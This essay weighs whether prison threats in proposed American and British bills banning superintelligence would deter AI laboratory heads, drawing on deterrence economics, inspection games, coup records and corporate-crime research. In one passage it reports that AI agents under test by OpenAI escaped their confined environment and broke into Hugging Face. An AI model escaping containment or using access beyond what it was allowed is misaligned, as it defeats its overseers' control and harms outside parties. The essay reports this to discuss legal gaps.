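# Whether the Threat of Prison Deters Executives Who Believe AI Will Decide the Future

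## What is threatened, and against whom

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would ban building the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence and imprison anyone who did so. Both bills rely partly on the threat of prison to deter people from breaking the ban. Whether the threat would work depends on who faces it, and the heads of AI laboratories are an unusual group.

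Suppose a law forbids training any AI system above a certain size. The head of a laboratory has the computers, staff and money to train one. He believes that whoever first builds transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the course of civilization, will decide humanity's future, and that if he stops, a rival he trusts less will build it instead. Would he still go ahead if he could be caught and imprisoned for up to 20 years?

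People outside the laboratories also believe in such a race. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" in the week the American bill came out. Both bills would ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses human beings in every area.

### How a threat of punishment works

Criminologists distinguish general deterrence, in which the prospect of punishment keeps people from offending, from specific deterrence, in which someone who has been punished is discouraged from offending again. A ban on advanced AI depends almost entirely on general deterrence. A laboratory head who believes that the first system will decide the future needs to break the ban only once, so deterring him from a second offence would come too late.

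The classical theory of deterrence goes back to Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which argued that the force of a threat depends on how likely, how severe and how prompt the punishment is. A law can be strong on one of these and weak on the others. A twenty-year sentence is severe, but prosecutors may need years to build a case about a secret training run. A leader who expects transformative AI within two or three years may reckon that his system will have changed the world before the verdict.

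Deterrence depends on what the offender believes. Drivers slow down for a speed camera they notice, whether or not it works. A laboratory head likewise discounts the maximum sentence in a statute by how likely he thinks it is that someone will detect the training run, that prosecutors will charge him, that a jury will convict him, and that he will then serve the time. An executive who watched President Trump pardon Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, may think the last of these much less likely. People can also overestimate the risk and fear a law that nobody enforces.

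A criminal law can prevent offences by incapacitation as well as deterrence. Incapacitation removes the offender's ability to commit the offence, whatever he wants. Prison does this to a burglar, but it does less to the head of a large laboratory, because his engineers can carry on without him. Incapacitating an AI project therefore means taking away its chips or trained models. A law that fails to deter an executive can still work by taking away his means to act.

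Criminal law also marks conduct as wrong. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages merely move money, whereas a conviction condemns publicly and can support court orders that withdraw a model or force a company to reform. Slabe proposes a new corporate offence, under which a developer whose AI system causes serious harm would be guilty unless it could prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe expects few convictions and wants the offence mainly to change how the industry behaves. That hope rests on condemnation as much as on fear. A board member, an investor or a young engineer may refuse to take part in a crime without working out the odds of going to prison, and so may a laboratory head who thinks of himself as law-abiding. This influence of condemnation also makes the effect of prison hard to isolate. If every company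 obeyed a ban from the day it passed, nobody could tell from that alone whether the reason was the prison sentence, the loss of chips or respect for the law.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

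The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, according to the bill's section-by-section summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

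Of the two measures, the pause is the better deterrent because its limit is clearer. An engineer can add up the operations in a training run, so a laboratory head would know fairly well whether he was breaking the rule. But lawyers could dispute for years whether a system exceeds human cognition "across a broad range of domains". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. An unclear limit probably makes conviction less certain, since the defendant can say he honestly believed his system was legal. It might also make a cautious executive stay well within the law, but one in a hurry is more likely to take the doubt as permission.

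Penalties would apply to any person or entity that tries to violate or circumvent the pause or the ban, so prosecutors could act before a system is finished. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The sponsors' summary refers to "persons" in general and does not single out executives, so an engineer who knowingly ran the training could also face prison.

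Sanders and Casar describe the sentence as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some of those federal penalties are harsher, such as the Atomic Energy Act's minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority. The comparison shows how serious the sponsors think the conduct is, but it is little evidence that prison would deter it. Governments stop private citizens from building atomic bombs in large part through incapacitation, by controlling the uranium and plutonium.

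A heavy sentence would also make conviction less certain. The Supreme Court upheld senior officers' convictions over violations by their staff in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). Under these rulings, an officer can be convicted without having taken part in the violation or known of it, unless he shows that he was powerless to prevent it. But as Slabe points out, the Court has largely kept strict criminal liability to offences with modest penalties, and it presumes that prosecutors must prove fault where the penalty and the stigma are severe. The bill's 20-year offence would therefore probably require proof of what the laboratory head knew or intended.

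Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and in the week of its release Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it to revive it.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drew up the bill, and that it would create criminal offences that could carry prison sentences. Bills introduced this way often have no full printed text at first, so the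 best guide to the penalties is the version ControlAI published beforehand, though Parliament's text may differ in detail.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* goes much further than its American counterpart. An individual who develops, deploys or operates a superintelligent system could go to prison for life. The development offence covers recklessness as well as intent, and includes work that only brings such a system closer. Anyone who deliberately sets out to automate AI research would face the same maximum sentence. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Deceiving the regulator or obstructing an inspector would carry up to two years in prison.

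The draft more plainly targets people in charge. Anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence would count as having committed it. To avoid liability, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid involvement. In sentencing, judges would have to consider whether the offender held executive or senior decision-making authority.

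Its drafters also seem to have anticipated well-meaning defendants. Intending the work "to produce benefits of any kind" would be no defence to a charge of intentional development. A leader who sincerely thought he was saving the world from a worse rival would be as guilty as one who wanted a higher share price. On conviction, the court would have to order the forfeiture of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system), code and hardware, and would normally have them destroyed. For someone who cares more about the system than about his own liberty, that could be a heavier penalty than prison, if it comes before he has put the system to use.

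But the draft has a narrow reach. Work done wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence, so the head of an American company that trains its models in America could ignore the draft. Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, is the laboratory most obviously at risk.

Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two Houses signed a letter supporting the bill. The government opposes it. The bill's second reading, the first full debate, was due on November 13. Pinsent Masons note that private members' bills very rarely become law.

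### What the law threatens now

The American states that have legislated on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, chose civil penalties, which are fines a court can impose without a criminal conviction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws regulate disclosure, and neither threatens executives with prison for building too powerful a system. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on computing can absorb the fines.

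Even the duty to report has gaps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confined environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Slabe cites two lawyers, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the incident. Slabe adds that no existing criminal offence squarely fits what happened, because the agents are not legal persons and have no guilty mind. Today's laboratory heads have therefore never had to weigh a serious prospect of prison against their plans for AI, so their conduct so far is little evidence of how they would do so.

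### Two kinds of offender

Without direct evidence, the closest substitute is evidence from two groups of people who have faced prison. A profit-motivated offender breaks the law for money, position or the firm's earnings. A mission-driven leader runs a project mainly for the effect he expects it to have on the world, and most such leaders never become offenders.

A profit-motivated company head and a mission-driven one might each have to decide whether to continue a forbidden training run. The first wants the market that the new system would open, and prison and the dissolution of his company would take away nearly everything he hoped to gain from the offence. The mission-driven head wants a certain kind of future. If the system works before the police arrive, he may have secured that future whatever happens to him afterwards, so the same penalties would take away less of what he wanted.

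The threat of prison may still deter an executive who believes AI will decide the future. He may think that the system will turn out well only if he is there to guide it, in which case going to prison would endanger his mission as well as his freedom. He also needs a company, employees and many chips, and could lose them all on the day he is indicted. And he may simply be afraid of prison, as most people are.

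One way to tell a mission-driven leader from a profit-motivated one is to ask what each would do if a competitor he trusted could build the same system, to the same effect, and leave him with neither money nor credit. A purely mission-driven leader would step aside with some relief, while a purely profit-motivated one would keep going. Hardly anyone faces so clear a choice, and real people have mixed motives. The same man can own a large stake in his company, enjoy running it and sincerely believe that humanity is safer with him in charge. The belief may even grow out of the stake, since a person who profits from a race has reason to find the case for racing convincing. AI leaders' statements about their purposes are limited evidence of their motives, because talk of saving humanity also attracts recruits and investors.

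No study has tested how AI executives respond to the threat of prison. Research on corporate crime covers people in similar circumstances, who have lawyers and boards, and families and reputations to lose. Some of the people covered by research on lawbreaking for a cause may resemble AI executives in their beliefs, but they seldom had a company worth billions of dollars to protect.

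## How much punishment it takes when the stakes seem unlimited

A mission-driven leader may want the result of his offence so much that no sentence could outweigh it. Putting his decision into numbers shows when that is true, and the usual method is the economist Gary Becker's. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

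Becker wrote the offender's expected utility, the average value to him of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that detection leads to conviction. Y is what he gains from the offence, f is the punishment in the same units, and U converts gains and losses into how much he cares about them. Becker defined Y as income "monetary plus psychic", so the formula also covers a man who breaks the law to save the world. If every unit of gain or loss matters to him equally, the threat deters him when p times f is larger than Y.

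The numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI executives, and they serve only to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose a 20-year sentence counts as 1 unit of pain, the chance of detection is 0.3, and the chance of conviction after detection is 0.5. The expected punishment is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 units, or three years in prison if every year hurts equally. A profit-motivated executive who values the gain from the offence as much as one year of freedom, or 0.05 units, will obey the law because the expected punishment is three times the gain.

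Now suppose a leader values his side's victory in the AI race at 100 units and thinks the forbidden training run would raise the chance of victory by one percentage point. His expected gain is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. The expected punishment is still 0.15 units, so he goes ahead. Even if he were certain to serve the full 20 years, the punishment would only equal his gain. At the original odds, the punishment would have to hurt nearly seven times as much as 20 years in prison to match that gain, and even more if he hoped for a pardon.

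Legislators cannot make prison seven times worse. Becker measured the cost of a prison term as the earnings the prisoner gives up plus the value he places on his lost freedom, counting later years for less. By this measure, a term costs a rich executive more than it costs most people. But doubling a 20-year term to 40 years less than doubles its cost, and a life sentence can take only the years he has left.

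The alternative is to make punishment more likely. In Becker's formula, certainty and severity are interchangeable for someone indifferent to risk, since halving the probability and doubling the sentence leaves the expected punishment unchanged. Becker pointed out that a government facing such offenders could save money on police and courts by convicting very few people and punishing them very harshly. But he also reported that judges commonly believe offenders respond more to certainty than to severity, and he cited two early studies that usually found this pattern for seven serious felonies in the American states. His theory implies that offenders who respond this way like taking risks. An executive who has staked a company on an untried technology may like risk too, though data on robbery and car theft are weak evidence about executives.

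Another weakness of relying on rare but harsh punishment is that inspectors also respond to incentives. Spengler, an economist at the University of York, cites the political scientist George Tsebelis's objection that Becker's result holds only if the chance of detection doesn't depend on what inspectors and offenders do. In Tsebelis's analysis, a heavier penalty allows inspectors to inspect less, and offending returns to its old level. A 20-year maximum sentence would therefore be a poor substitute for inspectors who look for secret training runs.

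### Is such a leader really beyond deterrence?

The leader with 100 units at stake is impossible to deter only if four conditions hold, each of which is open to doubt: he values victory that highly, the violation would change the outcome, he trusts his estimate of one percentage point, and he permits himself any act with a good enough expected result.

A value of 100 units means that he would accept a certain 20 years in prison to raise his chance of winning by one percentage point. Some people might, but talk of saving humanity does not show that they would. The value also depends on who would win in his place. If he thinks humanity has an 80% chance of a good future if he wins and a 70% chance if his rival does, his victory is worth only a tenth of humanity's future. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders urges people building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do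 roughly most things a human can) to make this comparison and weigh it against the dangers of racing. Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI working on how to control such systems, thinks some Western laboratories would be more responsible winners than others, but is unsure by how much.

Even a tenth of the future can outweigh any prison term for someone who counts billions of future lives. Some philosophers and economists answer that nobody's utility should grow without limit. They often use the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. A ceiling on utility resolves the puzzle, because larger prizes eventually add almost nothing. A leader with such a ceiling could not justify every violation just by imagining more future lives. The argument rules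 out infinite stakes, but it doesn't establish whether the ceiling is, say, 100 units or a million, so the stakes could still be too high for prison to matter.

A leader can easily misjudge whether the violation would change the outcome, which is partly a technical question. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a contest between two countries in which one trails by six months and at first gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leading country's ideas. If the leading country stops, the other gradually runs out of ideas to absorb and needs 12 months to catch up. A laboratory head who is ahead may therefore overestimate how quickly a rival would catch up if he obeyed the law.

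An executive who is behind may overestimate what he would gain by breaking a pause. In Gan's scenario, a trailing country that secretly breaks a 36-month pause on its first day overtakes the leader but still reaches the most advanced AI second, because its research is slow and it no longer has anyone to copy. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario about states, so a laboratory head can't use them to calculate his own odds, but they show how a violation could win a temporary lead without changing the final result. Saunders similarly warns people not to "race your own shadow", by which he means racing because a competitor seems close without checking whether it is.

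The one percentage point is also a guess, because there is no record of past races from which to calculate it. If the true figure is minus one, the leader is risking prison to harm his own cause. He will probably overestimate the figure, because when someone compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit, that estimate tends to be too high.

For this reason some philosophers distrust very large expected values that rest on thin evidence, and others would ignore very small probabilities. One percentage point is too large to ignore, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that, so discounting for thin evidence is the better reply. Saunders suggests that benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not justify imposing a serious risk on others, but that benefits of ten times the costs might, for someone confident that his estimates are not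 wrong by a factor of ten. If the leader divided his expected gain of 1 unit by ten to allow for error, it would fall to 0.1. The expected cost is 0.15, so the original threat of prison would deter him after all.

An executive may also refuse to break the law even though he expects good results from breaking it. Saunders describes a race as a situation in which someone who believes the world is better off if he wins does something bad for others because it helps him win. Several laboratory heads can reason this way at once, but they cannot all be the safest person to win. If each of them broke a ban because of that belief, they would start the race the ban was meant to prevent.

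Saunders therefore recommends rules that would be good for anyone in a similar position to follow, including people who misjudge that position. He would have anyone in a race write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. His example is the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined for fear that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first. When it became clear that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but most of his colleagues stayed.

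Such rules will not restrain everyone. Most people accept some exceptions, such as breaking an unjust law to save a life, and a leader who thinks human survival is at stake will probably consider his case an exception too. Some executives have defended gambling on expected value, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who later went to prison for fraud. Saunders also recalls a discussion of OpenAI's draft safety framework in which a senior executive asked, in effect, whether he could not imagine wanting to release a system that the company had rated a critical danger. OpenAI later promised not to release such systems unless it first reduced the risk. One person's memory of a question about company policy is weak evidence about lawbreaking, but the executive apparently wanted to leave room to judge each case by its expected result.

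### What getting caught does to the mission

So far we have considered prison as the only consequence of getting caught. For a leader who cares mainly about his mission, the damage to that mission may matter more.

Scholars of terrorism have had to think about people who value a cause more than their own lives. Trager and Zagorcheva, in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005), define motivation as how far someone values political goals above things such as life, liberty, property and social standing. They accept that threats to life and liberty may not deter the most motivated groups, but argue that a state can still deter these groups from some actions by threatening their political goals. AI executives are not terrorists, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who values a cause above their own freedom.

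Suppose that a violation nobody detects would add five percentage points to the leader's chance of winning. If inspectors do detect it, the authorities halt the project and remove him, which leaves his chance ten points lower than if he had obeyed. Let q be the chance of detection. A leader who cares only about the mission breaks the law when

5(1 − q) > 10q

which is true when q is below 5/15, or one in three. The length of the sentence appears nowhere in this condition. Neither does the value he places on victory, because multiplying both sides by a hundred or a million leaves the threshold at one in three. The enormous stakes that seemed to put him beyond deterrence raise the cost of getting caught as much as they raise the reward for getting away with it.

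If the chance of detection is 0.3, as in the first example, this leader would still go ahead, expecting to gain half a point on average. At 0.35, he would expect to lose a quarter of a point and would obey. Deterring him with longer sentences would be much harder. If he also fears prison, and victory is again worth 100 units to him, a 20-year sentence reduces his expected gain by only 0.15 of a point when the chance of detection is 0.3. The sentence would have to hurt him more than three times as much to change his mind.

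Gan reaches a similar threshold for two countries that have agreed to pause. In his example, each country gets 2.5 units if both keep the agreement. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and resumes its own work. Compared with keeping the agreement, cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so the threat of discovery deters it when the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Both results are near one third only because of the numbers chosen. In either case, deterrence can work without near-certain detection, but it requires the would-be violator to calculate correctly, since a country that cheated at Gan's threshold would succeed 68% of the time.

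The threshold depends on how much an undetected violation would gain the mission and how much detection would cost it.

| Situation | Points gained if undetected | Points lost if detected | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Project at an early stage, with a one-in-five chance of working | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Obeying the law leaves him only a 2% chance of winning | 5 | 2 | 71% |
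| Colleagues carry on almost as well without him | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Detection does the mission no harm | 5 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

Getting caught can lower a leader's chance of success by ten points only if obeying the law would leave him at least a ten percent chance. Trager and Zagorcheva stress that deterrence involves an offer as well as a threat, because the person who holds back must end up with something he prefers to punishment. The temporary pause in the American bill offers something of this kind, since a laboratory that obeyed could later apply for a charter to build advanced AI. The permanent ban on superintelligence offers much less to a leader whose whole mission is to build it. If obeying would leave him almost no chance of success, getting caught can't reduce that chance by much. He might see the ban differently if it also bound his rivals.

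The loss also shrinks if the project can continue without him. Trager and Zagorcheva note that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only when few others are willing to fill their roles, and that in modern terrorist networks others often are. The same is true of a large AI laboratory. Unless its head considers himself irreplaceable, his arrest alone would probably not set the mission back by ten points.

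### Detection before the work is finished

Detecting a forbidden system protects the public only if it happens before the system is ready. Mathematical models of inspections account for this timing. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as soon as possible. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) defines a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose.

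For a secret training run, the critical time ends when the leader can use the system or send copies of it out of reach. Suppose investigators would eventually uncover 50% of such runs, but only 20% before that point. A leader who thinks a late discovery cannot hurt the mission will compare the 20%, rather than the 50%, with the one-in-three threshold, and will go ahead despite an even chance of eventually being caught.

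The authorities also need time to act on what they find. If a company's lawyers can delay a shutdown order for two months, inspectors must find the run two months sooner.

The time available to detect a violation can also shrink. In Gan's scenario, both countries stop improving their AI during the pause but keep adding computing power, so a secret project takes less time if it starts later. A trailing country needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. By Gan's formula, a level of monitoring that gives a 32% chance of timely detection at first gives about 17% after two years. The same problem would arise under a long domestic ban if companies kept accumulating chips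 for permitted uses.

Catching projects early also makes deterrence easier. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that a plot is less likely to succeed when it has barely begun, so a smaller risk of detection or a milder punishment is enough to deter people from starting. In the example above, a leader whose project has a one-in-five chance of working expects to gain one point instead of five. He would still lose ten points if caught, so a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter him. This supports punishing attempts, as the American bill does, and covering work that merely brings superintelligence closer, as the British draft does.

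Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge, however, that early stages are often the hardest to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether developers are obeying limits on AI research, including some for finding covert projects. These methods are candidates for use under an international agreement, and how likely they are to expose a secret project in time is unknown. A laboratory head would have to guess, and an optimistic one would assume the chance is low.

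### Winners whom nobody can prosecute

A leader may also expect to escape punishment by winning. Coup plotters are in this position because they can appoint the prosecutors if they succeed, so the government they tried to overthrow can punish them only if they fail.

A leader who expects such impunity thinks he could face prison only if he loses. If he gives himself a 70% chance of winning, the expected punishment in the first example falls from 0.15 units to 0.045. That is less than the 0.05 units the profit-motivated executive stood to gain, so prison would not deter the leader even if he valued victory no more than that executive valued his profit.

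Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, by political scientists who have collected data on every coup attempt since the Second World War, reports that most leaders of failed coups survive and typically face punishment. The former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro, for example, was sentenced in September 2025 to 27 years and three months in prison. But the article cites an estimate that 40% of conspirators are treated relatively leniently, often with demotion or dismissal. Prison also does not always end a plotter's mission. Hugo Chávez was jailed for a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency six years later.

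Most would-be coup plotters probably wait until they expect to win. Attempts are rare, with a given country seeing one in about 4% of years, and about half succeed, which is a high rate for something so dangerous. *coups and regimes*, a self-published analysis, counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a larger registry, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, also self-published, finds in a statistical model that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup.

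People willing to risk execution thus seem to hold back when they expect to fail, as the mission calculation predicts. It is harder to tell whether the prospect of impunity encourages them, because a plotter who expects to win expects both power and freedom from prosecution, and their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

In South Korea, successful plotters went unpunished for a long time, though not permanently. General Chun Doo-hwan seized power between December 1979 and May 1980 with the help of General Roh Tae-woo, and the two men held the presidency in turn until 1993. Waters reports in *Korean Constitutionalism and the 'Special Act' to Prosecute Former Presidents* that prosecutors in Seoul spent 14 months on the case and questioned 269 people. In July 1995 they announced that they had "no authority to prosecute" the leaders of a successful coup, though they recognized that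 those leaders had acted criminally.

Public anger over the two men's secret funds helped change that. In December 1995 the legislature passed a special law that excluded their years in power from the 15-year time limit on prosecution. Five of the nine Constitutional Court judges considered the law unconstitutional, one fewer than the six needed to strike it down. A court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to 22½ years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean Prosecutor Urges Chun’s Death Penalty Be Upheld*. The president pardoned both men at the end of 1997, and they went free, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jailed Ex-Presidents Go Free in South Korea*. If Chun had foreseen all this in 1979, he would have expected 16 years at liberty, half of them as president, and then about two years in prison.

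The head of an AI laboratory has no troops, so winning would put him beyond prosecution only if his system gave him power to rival the government's, or if the government came to depend on him too much to put him on trial. Whether he expects either outcome depends largely on how powerful he thinks AI will become, the same belief that makes him value winning so highly. If he expects only a profitable product, he must also expect the courts to be working as usual when the police find out, but if he expects transformative AI, he may not believe he will ever be tried. If the system then falls short of his expectations, he will learn of his mistake only after he has committed the crime.

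## Prison threats and executives who break the law for profit

The profit-motivated executive in the first worked example obeys the law because he expects a punishment three times as large as his gain. The evidence that real executives behave this way is much weaker than criminologists long expected. In *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control* (1982), John Braithwaite and Gilbert Geis argued that deterrence is doubtful for ordinary crimes such as burglary but may well be strong for crimes committed on behalf of a company. If so, prison should deter at least those laboratory heads who mainly want money, and only the mission-driven ones would be a problem. Some of the later findings that are hardest to reconcile with this theory came from Braithwaite's own research.

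### Why executives should be easy to deter

Braithwaite and Geis pointed out that corporate crimes are usually calculated risks and rarely crimes of passion, so a change in the odds should change an executive's decision. An executive also has more to lose than a burglar, including his job, social standing and comfortable family life. He plans ahead, and a conviction would wreck his plans. Prison also humiliates him, whereas a young offender may even gain status among his friends by going there. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* repeats much of this argument but concludes that companies respond less to legal threats than the argument implies.

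Most of these points apply to the heads of AI laboratories, who have at least as much to lose as other executives. But planning ahead makes them easier to deter only if they are planning for their careers rather than for humanity's future.

The best evidence for the standard belief comes from price-fixing, in which competing companies secretly agree on what to charge. American courts have sent executives to prison for it, including vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse in 1961. After Australia passed a tougher competition law in 1974, executives there told researchers they had abandoned some price-fixing agreements because of it. Braithwaite and Geis also cite a study of American bread makers by the economist Michael Block and colleagues, which found that prosecutions reduced price-fixing by the prosecuted companies and by others.

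The bread study is the stronger evidence, because the Australian executives had an obvious reason to present themselves as law-abiding. But prison cannot explain its result, since no court had ever jailed anyone for fixing the price of bread. Fines averaged only 0.3% of the companies' annual sales. The main deterrent seems to have been the lawsuits that followed a conviction, in which the companies had to pay three times the damage they had caused. Such lawsuits take away the money that the price-fixers broke the law to get. For a mission-driven leader, the nearest equivalent would be forfeiting his trained model, as in the British draft.

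Coal mining provides further evidence that companies respond to enforcement. Congress toughened mine safety law in 1941 and 1969, the government spent much more on enforcement each time, and deaths fell sharply. A 1952 law without such an increase in spending had no effect on deaths. Braithwaite and Geis considered this the most impressive evidence for deterrence, though inspectors can also save lives by pointing out dangers mine owners had overlooked. Either way, the improvement followed the spending, and a ban on advanced AI with few inspectors would more closely resemble the 1952 law.

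### What the pooled studies found

Individual cases like these are easy to cherry-pick. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, tried to collect all the evidence for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. They searched 41 databases and other sources up to the summer of 2012 and found 265 eligible studies, ranging from laboratory experiments to analyses of official records. Many did not report enough data to calculate an effect size. The reviewers averaged the rest separately by type of measure and by whether the offenders were people or companies.

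The table gives their averages for studies that compared threats or punishments with offending at a single point in time. A positive number means people or companies facing more of the measure offended less. Zero means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least that far from zero if the measure had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

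| Measure | Effect on people | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.029 (p = 0.60; 11 effects) | 0.083 (p = 0.11; 10 effects) |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 0.095 (p = 0.04; 2 effects) | −0.061 (p = 0.31; 18 effects) |
| Several measures combined | 0.096 (p = 0.045; 5 effects) | 0.114 (p = 0.03; 6 effects) |

Punitive sanctions on people are the closest match to the prison threat in the AI bills. Their average correlation with offending was 0.029, which means that differences in punishment would account for less than a tenth of 1% of the differences in offending. Six other studies, which compared groups of people instead, gave almost the same result.

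But the reviewers counted guilty verdicts, prosecutions and fines as "punitive sanctions" along with jail sentences, and some studies measured only how likely people thought prosecution was. An average over such different penalties cannot show what a 20-year sentence would do.

This result does not prove that punishment has no effect, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.08 to 0.14. That range includes a slight backlash, no effect, and a deterrent effect larger than the average for combined measures. For the two studies that followed people over time, the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.52, which rules out very little. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough data.

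Data quality is also a problem. Authorities tend to punish most where offending is most common, which can make punishment look useless or harmful even when it prevents some crime. Other weaknesses make deterrence look stronger than it is. The reviewers found larger deterrent effects in studies that were not experiments and in those that did not control for other influences, such as damage to a company's reputation.

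The result for combined measures looks more encouraging, but an effect of 0.096 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in offending. It is also hard to interpret because some studies in this category merged several questions into one score, such as how likely people thought prosecution and inspection were. A merged score often measures more accurately how threatened someone feels, and this alone could produce a higher correlation. It is a reasonable guess that governments deter more crime by using several measures at once, but this result does not establish it.

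Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) published a later version of the review, *What Works?*, with 80 effects from 58 studies. They again found a consistent deterrent effect only for combined measures, on both people and companies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect, and that effect was on companies. In the 2014 version, regulation had worked consistently only on people. Because the finding changed from one group to the other between versions, it is not a firm basis for policy. They recommended regular inspections that include some cooperation or education, and expected a mixture of measures to work best.

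Braithwaite, commenting on this version in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), thought corporate crime scholars would be surprised at how many useful, if limited, studies it had found. The American AI bill does combine several measures, adding the dissolution of companies and a new regulator to the threat of prison. But nobody has pooled studies of offenders with as much at stake as the head of a leading AI laboratory.

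### How managers respond to invented cases

Official records omit undiscovered crimes and do not show what a manager was thinking. Some researchers therefore give people vignettes, which are short invented cases with randomly varied details, and ask them what they would do in the manager's place.

Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, gave two groups of businesspeople two pollution cases. In one, a manager ignores an environmental agency's order. In the other, he deliberately releases a toxic substance into a waterway at levels far above the legal limit. The researchers varied whether the industry was healthy or losing ground to foreign competitors, whether a superior had ordered the offence, and how ethical the company's managers were, among other details. They found that the strongest deterrents were credible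 legal penalties and the prospect that people in the firm who mattered to the manager would find out.

This evidence supports deterrence more strongly than the pooled studies do, but the effect depends on a credible penalty. A laboratory head who thinks prosecutors would never dare to charge him does not face the kind of threat that worked here. Disapproval inside the firm may not restrain him either if he has hired people who share his beliefs about AI.

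The 2013 experiment built on one published in 1996 by the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson, which covered price-fixing, bribery, fraud and environmental offences. For respondents who strongly objected to an offence, the costs and benefits hardly mattered, because they would not commit it anyway. The threat of punishment deterred respondents with weaker objections, as did the prospect of disapproval from people they knew.

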